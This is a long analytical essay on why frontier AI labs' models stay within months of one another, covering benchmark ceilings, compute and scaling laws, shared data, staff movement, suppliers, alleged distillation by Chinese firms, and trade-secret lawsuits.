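Scores bunch together as a benchmark nears its ceiling. For two models at 169 and 174 on the index, the formula predicts nearly equal ARC-AGI scores of 99.3% and 99.7%. For the same models, it predicts 45% and 70% on a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 170. A chart of scores on an old benchmark will therefore show labs converging even if their capabilities are not.

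The index corrects for most of this, because a test on which both models score near 100% has little effect on the estimated gap between them. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Faulty questions are harder to correct for. If a test's answer key contains errors, a perfect model might score only 95%, and the formula would count the missing 5% as a lack of ability, which would bring the top models' estimates closer together. Mantell and Stewart summarised a recent round of reviews in which Epoch AI judged one of eight benchmarks sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

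Scores are also less certain for the most capable models. The 90% interval was under four points wide for GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and over six points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. The wider interval is equivalent to more than five months of progress, which is as large as most of the gaps between labs.

Labs' models can also look alike because the labs tune them for the same benchmarks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. The best measurement of the effect is for open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private, and found that open models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Some of that difference could arise because the private tests measure other skills. If tuning explains all of it, tuning shortens the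 apparent lag by about four months. The effect should be smaller among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because if all three tune equally hard, their scores all rise and the gaps stay about the same.

Shared benchmarks may also make the models' actual capabilities more alike. Dave and colleagues call benchmarks coordination devices because a popular one defines what counts as progress and gives every lab the same target. They designed their simulation so that benchmarks reward reasoning and coding more than customers need them, and labs that follow the scores invest more in those skills. Keeping the questions private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. A simulation can't show how strongly benchmarks influence real labs, but it does offer one explanation of how labs could develop similar strengths without communicating.

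### Labs that drop off the list

The selection effect is easier to measure. The table shows how many index points each lab's best model was behind the leader in mid-August, calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | leader | 5.6 | leader |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | leader | 0.8 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
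| Google | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| xAI | no score | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot | no score | 9.4 | 5.2 |

If the top five labs are chosen afresh each August, their average distance from the lead has stayed at about three months. Counting the leader as zero, the average was 1.5 points in 2024, 3.6 in 2025 and 3.5 in 2026, which I converted to months using the rate of progress at the time. The five labs that were on top in 2024 fell further behind, from an average of three months that year to seven in 2025 and nearly six in 2026. Replacing the labs that fell behind therefore roughly halves the apparent gap. The 2024 figures are the least certain, since gaps of a point or two are well within the error of those early scores. Mistral accounts for much of the spread in 2026.

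The French lab Mistral launched Mistral Large 2 on 24 July 2024, two and a half points behind the leader. Two years later, the best of its models that had been scored, Mistral Medium 3.5, was about 17 months behind. Meta fell just as far behind and then recovered. Its Llama 3.1-405B was one point behind the leader in July 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was more than 11 points behind in April 2025, and Epoch AI scored no newer Meta model for a year. By March 2026 Meta was 25 points, or almost 22 months, behind. Meta's Muse Spark, launched on 8 April, cut the gap to six points.

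Google's position has changed faster. It held the record with Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November to 11 December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within two points of the record in February 2026. Google then released no comparable model while its rivals kept launching, and when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Google's best model was 12 points behind. Gemini 4 Argon reduced the gap to three points on 13 October, and Fable 5.2 widened it to eight on 9 November.

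A ranking of the labs on 12 October would have put Google about ten months behind the leader, and a ranking on 13 October would have put it less than three months behind. Google had made that progress earlier. According to Mantell and Stewart, some of its partners had been using Argon since 30 September.

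## What the labs share: chips, data and methods

At the end of 2025, the five frontier labs with the most computing power had amounts within a factor of three of one another. A threefold advantage gives a lab a lead of roughly five to eight months, about the size of the larger capability gaps between those labs in 2026. Labs that buy similar chips, train on much of the same text and use the same published methods would build similar models even if they ignored each other. These shared inputs can explain much of why the labs are so close in capability, but they are a poor predictor of which lab leads.

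### Similar ideas, money and machines

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, asked friends at frontier labs why the best models stay so close in capability. He came away with three reasons: intense competition, a similar pool of ideas and research directions, and roughly similar access to capital and computing power. The last two are causes the labs share. Krishnan gave no figures, but outsiders can check much of what he said.

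Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, and much of their pretraining text comes from the public internet. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the chips the labs use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for all three.

The labs' spending on computing power is similar in scale, though not equal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Anthropic was reportedly on course to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, roughly half OpenAI's rate.

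### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. The error measures how badly the model predicts text, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, written mostly at OpenAI. (One of the authors was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.) When they divided computing power sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the error L followed

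L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and C₀ is a constant. Tripling C multiplies the error by 3^−0.05, or 0.947, so a lab with three times the computing power gets an error about 5% lower. The shape of the network hardly mattered. At about the same size, a network with 6 layers came within 3% of one with 48.

The 2020 formula lets the error fall all the way to zero, which can't happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later formulas add a floor. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use

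L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7.

Under this formula, tripling the computing power removes about 16% of the reducible error, the part above the floor, but little reducible error remains in frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. The formula predicts an error of 1.78 for a model trained with that much computing power and 1.79 for one trained with a third as much. The second decimal place is unreliable because researchers fitted the formula to far smaller models, but in general even a large advantage in computing power brings only a small improvement in prediction.

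A small improvement in prediction can still matter to customers, so the time a lab with less computing power needs to catch up matters too. If a lab has k times its rival's computing power and the amount used in training grows by a factor of g each year, the rival reaches the lab's current amount after ln k / ln g years, whatever the exponent of the scaling law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, so a threefold advantage gives a lead of ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. The 90% interval for g, 4 to 6, gives a lead of between seven and nine and a half months.

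Eight months is too long if the rival's methods also improve in the meantime. Gundlach and colleagues assume that better methods make computing power 2.8 times as effective each year. If every lab gets that improvement, effective computing power grows by 5 × 2.8, or 14-fold, a year, and a threefold advantage amounts to a lead of only five months. The actual lead should be between five and eight months, because labs share some improvements and keep others to themselves.

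### How unequal the labs are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five labs used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last two columns give each lab's distance from OpenAI in months, first based on growth in computing power alone and then also including shared improvements in methods.

| Lab | Chips in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Months behind OpenAI, computing power alone | Months behind, with shared methods |
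|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 7.8 | 4.7 |

Chip counts predict roughly the right gap between labs, since those furthest behind on Epoch AI's capability index trailed the leader by about five or six months in August. But they predict the wrong order. Anthropic led the index with about two thirds as many chips as OpenAI, and Google was nearly five months behind with almost as many chips as OpenAI.

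Part of the reason is that these totals cover everything a lab does, including serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab with fewer chips can use a larger share of them to train one model. The largest training run whose size Epoch AI lists as known was for Grok 4, which came from the lab with the fewest chips in the table.

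The selection effect plays a part here too, but the frontier labs have also increased their training compute at similar rates. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that it grew by a factor of four to five a year, both among frontier models in general and among the top models within leading companies. As long as rivals increase their computing power at the same rate, the leader stays the same number of months ahead.

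A lab that grows more slowly may not keep falling further behind. *Meek Models* compares a company whose spending on computing power rises about 3.6-fold a year with a developer who always spends $1,000 on a model. Cheaper chips and better methods help both. With the paper's figures, the gap in error widens for a little over three years and then narrows, because the company's error has little room left to fall, even as its spending keeps rising. The evidence from real models is mixed. Cheap models have narrowed the gap with the best ones on a common benchmark, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, the gap looked constant or growing.

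*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether such a gap closes depends on how it is measured. The gap must eventually vanish on a test with a maximum score, but the richer lab may stay ahead forever on a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can finish. If the ratio of computing power between frontier labs stays constant, the gap between them also stays constant on a scale that rises with the logarithm of computing power, as Epoch AI's index roughly does. Labs whose computing power grows at the same rate can therefore stay a few months apart for years.

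### When the chips arrive

New chips tend to reach the labs in waves. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, mostly because of Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. A second wave came with Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. According to *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Blackwell.

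Labs can start using new chips fairly soon after delivery. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a big delivery to CoreWeave can help all three labs in the same quarter or the next.

Data centres take longer to build. A site that draws a gigawatt of power, as much as about 750,000 American homes, takes about two years. Much of the capacity that opened in 2025 therefore resulted from decisions made in 2023 and 2024, when every lab was responding to the same surge in demand. During 2025 OpenAI tripled its power capacity to 1.9 gigawatts. By the end of the year Anthropic had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at an Amazon campus in Indiana, and xAI had about 550,000 at two sites in Memphis. These are year-end totals, so they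 are better evidence that the labs expanded in the same year than that they expanded in the same quarter.

The labs also rent computing capacity from many of the same companies. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Meta owns a lot of computing capacity but has also signed deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's Memphis data centres, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The chip shortage of 2026, when rental prices rose about 30%, affected everyone who rented.

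Google is the main exception because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, though its cloud business took about half of that. A delay at Nvidia would set back OpenAI's models much more than Google's. If Nvidia's release schedule set the pace for the whole industry, Google should have fallen out of sync with the other labs. Its position did swing more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's during 2026, but one lab's record over one year is weak evidence.

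Anthropic is a better test. Its Indiana campus uses Amazon's Trainium chips and accounts for about two fifths of its computing power, and it also rents TPUs. OpenAI relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia in 2025. Yet these two labs have been the closest pair at the top in 2026. The timing of any one chip therefore can't matter much. The more important common cause is probably that all the labs are adding computing power at about the same rate, whoever makes the chips.

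### How much is secret know-how

Labs with the same chips could still differ if one knew how to use them much better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with the computing power used to train each one and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They then fitted the equation

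ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder,

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the company term captures a developer's lasting advantage, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. The coefficient 0.79 means that three times the computing power would lift a score of 80% to about 85%.

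Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to computing power. For the best late model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the share was 88%. Between the two models, the best score rose from 30% to 85% and training computing power grew almost 5,000-fold. On the scale used in the researchers' equation, the score rose by 2.5. Computing power added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company know-how 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient than other OpenAI models, which subtracted 1.3.

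The 88% figure applies to the improvement in models between 2023 and 2025, not to the gap between rival models released in the same month. Computing power grew by a factor of thousands over those two years, but it differs among rivals by a factor of three at most. Know-how could therefore matter much more among rivals.

The company terms can be converted into rough estimates of computing efficiency. By these estimates, xAI got about 13 times as much out of each operation as a small developer, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9, Google 6 and Meta 5. The highest figure is less than three times the lowest, about the same as the spread in chips. But the standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the estimates, so the ranking is unreliable. Efficiency varied more within a company. After allowing for date and computing power, an efficient model (at the 90th percentile) used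 its computing power 41 times as well as an inefficient one (at the 10th) from the same developer.

The study is seriously limited here because it leaves out reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier, and relies on outside estimates of the computing power used to train closed models. Dropping those estimates did not change the main result. Adding the ten excluded reasoning models made computing power less dominant at the frontier, but it remained the largest factor.

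Shared know-how makes labs' capabilities more similar, and the biggest advances up to 2023 were shared. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most components had reduced the computing power needed by less than half, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. By contrast, the transformer's own efficiency advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better.

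Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing power of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since the LSTM. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both were published, Chinchilla scaling by DeepMind researchers, so every lab could use them. Because the gains grow with scale, labs with similar amounts of computing power get similar benefits.

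This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, and Gundlach and colleagues don't know which recipes the labs really used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another interpretation of the result, that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because they were building larger models. If so, growth in computing power would also have made the labs more alike by pointing their research in the same direction. Neither interpretation covers what labs have kept secret since 2023.

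### The same text

James Betker had been training models at OpenAI for almost a year when he published *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) on his personal blog. He had noticed that models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point if they are large enough and train for long enough. For example, image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. Betker concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that everything else serves to apply computing power to that dataset efficiently.

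His post contains no measurements, but Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) came close to testing its claim in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 snapshots of models in training and changed one ingredient at a time. For each version, they plotted the error on one collection of text against the error on another, or on a set of test questions. Changing the training data moved the whole curve, while replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, hardly moved it.

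This is consistent with the finding that the transformer was a huge advance, because a network's design affects how much computing power a lab needs to reach a given error, while the data affects what the model is good at once it gets there. Two labs with the same text should therefore end up with models that have similar strengths, even if one lab needs more computing power to train its model. However, the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had only about 420 million adjustable numbers, and the experiments stopped before post-training.

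How far this applies to frontier labs depends on how much text they have in common. All of them can collect the public web, but they also buy data, commission it from specialists and learn from their own customers. They don't publish their training sets, so nobody outside can measure the overlap. If Betker is right that names like ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets, data would explain the differences between labs as well as the similarities.

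### The same mistakes

If models share their inputs, they should also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

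Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging how often models share wrong answers, because some wrong answers are likely to mislead any reader, human or machine. Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger problem. Suppose the key to a four-choice test is wrong on 3% of questions and two models make independent mistakes. If each model is right 70% of the time, they will give the same answer on about 40% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is about 73%, because on most of those questions both models are right and the key is wrong. This could explain some of the similarity between accurate models. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when models rated job applicants, but they compared those models with human ratings, which also contain errors.

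Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so correctness can't explain why models answer them alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave each model 100 such requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models was 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest shared data sources or training text written by other models, the second of which would be a spillover.

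In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in response to Jiang and colleagues that answers to the same request are bound to look alike. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with genuinely different ideas still passed the 80% similarity mark that the earlier study had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the earlier study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither group collected answers from people, which would show how much of the remaining similarity is specific to AI.

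The critics' own experiment is more striking for frontier labs, because it used only models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The critics asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The comparison is also a cliché among people, which is presumably how it got into the training text.

### The same quarter, not the same afternoon

Shared inputs can lead labs to launch models in the same quarter, but small differences in construction, training and testing are enough to make two labs with identical inputs launch a month apart.

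Suppose a new chip gets two labs ready to launch in the same quarter, and each picks its launch day independently. If a year has 150 usable launch days, a quarter has about 38, so the chance that they launch on the same day is about 1 in 38. If they didn't share the chip and their launches could fall anywhere in the year, the chance would be 1 in 150. The shared chip makes a same-day launch about four times as likely, but still unlikely.

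## How knowledge passes from one lab to another

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They generally knew within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail.

If knowledge took a year to leak, leaks could not keep frontier labs as close as they are. OpenAI launched GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight and a half months apart, so a rival that needed a year to find out how GPT-5 worked would have been studying a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Some knowledge moves between labs much faster, in one reported case within a day. But the fastest routes mostly reveal what a model can do, while knowledge of how to build it spreads largely through people who already have it. The evidence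 for spillovers is strongest for the Chinese labs a few months behind the leaders and weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are closer together.

Citation studies find even longer delays than Mansfield did. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the second firm has used an idea and written about it, so these delays are much longer than the time it takes to learn of the idea.

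### How slow routes add up

A rival has several ways to learn the same thing, and it needs only one of them to work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long it takes someone to get an ability that a lab is withholding. The possible routes include independent development, theft, leaks, distillation and a competitor's release. Suppose that each route is equally likely to succeed in any month, however long it has already taken, and that the routes don't affect one another. If their average times are m₁, m₂ and so on, the average time until the first one succeeds is

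1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + …).

If a rival could gain an ability through any of five routes, each taking 20 months on average, it would have the ability after an average of 4 months. A lab could make every route slow and so still lose its lead quickly.

Catching up takes longer when a rival needs several pieces of knowledge together, such as a training method, the data for it and the settings that keep a large run stable, because the rival has to wait for the last piece to arrive. If five pieces take 4 months each on average, the wait for all five averages 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about nine months. This example uses made-up times and assumes that the pieces arrive independently. In practice, the routes by which knowledge spreads affect one another. A researcher who changes jobs, for example, may also know which published methods are worth trying.

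### Papers and open weights

Every rival can read about a published method on the day the paper appears, as happened with the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. When a lab releases a model with open weights (the numbers the model learned in training), rivals can also run the model, train it further and see how the network is laid out. They don't get the training data or the tasks the developer used in post-training.

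Much of this knowledge now flows from China to the West. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a count in which the share of new adaptations of open models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. It also reports that Western labs use Chinese models to help train their own. It gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American start-up that pretrained its model Inkling independently but also used synthetic data, which is training material written by another model.

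Frontier labs have become more reluctant to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers so that competitors would not benefit from them. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

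Six months is as long as most gaps between frontier labs. If OpenAI and Anthropic also hold back their best methods for that long, papers cannot have kept them within about five months of each other in 2026. Older papers can still explain why the labs all build the same general kind of model.

### People who change jobs

A researcher who moves to a rival brings unpublished knowledge, including which promising ideas failed. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's work on Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within a day of that move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic.

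Nolan's figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at 10 companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%). The table below combines Zeki's counts with retention figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported by Fortune (2025). Retention is the share of people hired over the previous two years who were still at the lab.

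| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Retention, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

Staff also move between the labs unevenly. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic should therefore have gained more know-how from rivals than it lost. This is consistent with its lead on Epoch AI's index in August, when it had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google. But the hiring could be a result of Anthropic's success as much as a cause, because researchers prefer to join a lab that is doing well. Some of the DeepMind staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

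The people who build these models are a small, closely connected group. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the links among them and shows OpenAI as the origin and destination of more moves than any other organisation. OpenAI had itself drawn heavily on Google Brain, one of Google's research groups. Engineers can also trade knowledge without changing jobs. Von Hippel's study of older industries in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) noted that much know-how is too specialised to appear in publications, and that the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

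Researchers can count how many people move between firms more easily than they can measure how much knowledge a new hire passes on. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises earlier research in which firms gained technical know-how by recruiting engineers from firms that had more of it. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traced AI workers across 16,000 American firms using job records from 2010 to 2023, and found that the benefit of hiring them depended on where they had worked before. Firms with few layers of management produced more versatile workers, who passed on more knowledge. Neither result is specific to frontier labs, where a new hire may know only one small part of a very large project.

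California law makes these moves easy. The statute in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) voids any contract to the extent that it stops someone from working in a lawful profession. Since January 2024, it has expressly covered all non-compete clauses in employment contracts, with a few exceptions. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* makes such clauses unenforceable regardless of where and when the employee signed them. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. The researcher may not take confidential files but will still remember what they learned at OpenAI.

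Publication rules meant to keep knowledge inside a lab may instead spread some of it by prompting researchers to leave for competitors. Zeki's researchers think this may have happened at DeepMind, where stricter rules may have made the lab less attractive to scientists. The evidence is only that the rules tightened and scientists left around the same time, and the staff Nolan interviewed also blamed rivals' pay and low morale.

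### Suppliers with several customers

Labs buy some of their post-training material from outside companies. These suppliers hire specialists to write questions and grade answers, or build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and a program scores the result. A supplier with several customers learns which skills each lab is paying for and can offer something similar to another lab, which may have to wait only as long as it takes to fill the order.

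The labs take the risk of leaks through shared suppliers seriously. When Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, Google and OpenAI moved to cut back their work with the company. This doesn't prove that Scale had ever passed anything on, and the contracts are confidential. A shared supplier can also make labs' models more alike without leaking anything. If three labs buy the same environment for training models to use spreadsheets, all three labs' models will get better at spreadsheets around the same time.

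A lab can also learn about a competitor by supplying it with computing power. Google and xAI both rent chips to Anthropic, so each knows how much capacity Anthropic has ordered from it and when that capacity becomes available. This could help either company guess when Anthropic will train its next model, but not how Anthropic will train it.

### Using a rival's product

On launch day, any competitor can pay for a new model and test it. This shows the competitor that an ability is achievable and that customers want it, so spending months developing the same ability is less risky. The spread of reasoning models is the best-known example.

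A product reveals much less about how its developer made it than about what it can do. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler points out that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both admit they don't fully understand how their own models work. A competitor that sees only a model's answers knows even less. It may learn that the model can now repair a large program without help, but not which of many changes to the training made that possible.

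### Distillation

Distillation avoids part of this problem because a competitor can imitate a stronger model without understanding it. The stronger model, called the teacher, writes answers or demonstrates how to complete tasks. Developers select the useful examples and train their own model, the student, on them.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a clear example of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. OpenAI had launched the first version of o1 that September. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which it reported in *China taps US AI models to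 train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

Distillation is common and legal in itself. Labs distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule.

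In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The table gives the main claims as reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

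| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | several Claude models, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude models, GPT-5 | Qwen's customer service and work as an agent |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude models, GPT-5 variants | Step 4's coding and work as an agent |
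| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies described resellers that hid where requests came from, premium subscriptions shared among many users, and prompts that got models to write out reasoning their developers had tried to keep hidden. Reasoning is especially useful for training a student model because it shows the method as well as the answer. The agencies also said MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. If so, distillation can start almost immediately, although training on the results takes longer.

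These accusations are not court findings. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is weaker than saying it directed them.

China rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who called them unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a different argument from the commerce ministry, which called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States.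 In July the ministry had gone further, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

The two governments had already discussed the matter privately. Reuters reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

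### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The launch dates suggest that Moonshot could have used Claude Fable 5's answers to improve Kimi K3, but not to pretrain it from the beginning. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Even if Moonshot began collecting answers on 1 June, it had only about six and a half weeks to train on them and launch. That is enough time for some extra post-training, but not for pretraining a large model. Caixin Global's account of the accusation also refers to post-training methods. Moonshot could have distilled earlier models for longer, as the agencies allege,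 but it still needed a strong pretrained network of its own before Fable 5's answers could help much.

Post-training gives a model much of its skill at coding and long tasks, but the best training examples are expensive to make. A company with few chips could save months by having a stronger model write them. This practice, called distillation, could therefore explain much of why the gap between labs has narrowed, even if it is not enough on its own to build a competitive model.

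The fact that Chinese labs trail American ones doesn't settle whether they depend on distilling American models. A lab that depends on another lab's model outputs for training would tend to stay behind it, but Chinese labs also have access to fewer advanced chips, which would leave them behind even if they distilled nothing.

Blocking distillation would better test how much it contributes to the narrow gap between American and Chinese labs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American labs get better at detecting distillation, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the main reason the gap is narrow, effective blocking should widen it, whereas Chinese labs should mostly keep pace if distillation is a minor reason. The comparison would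 need to cover many months, because the gap grows temporarily whenever an American lab launches a stronger model.

None of this explains why Anthropic and OpenAI are so close. The agencies accused only Chinese companies of distilling American models.

### Leaks, theft and lawsuits

Theft could in principle transfer more than any other route, because a lab can use stolen code or weights without having to reconstruct them. In 2024, according to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer, accusing the engineer of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The best-documented dispute between two frontier labs is xAI's civil suit against OpenAI.

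Eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, according to xAI's complaint. The company alleged that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code and internal documents to a personal device. It also said several of them had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. xAI sued Li in August and OpenAI in September.

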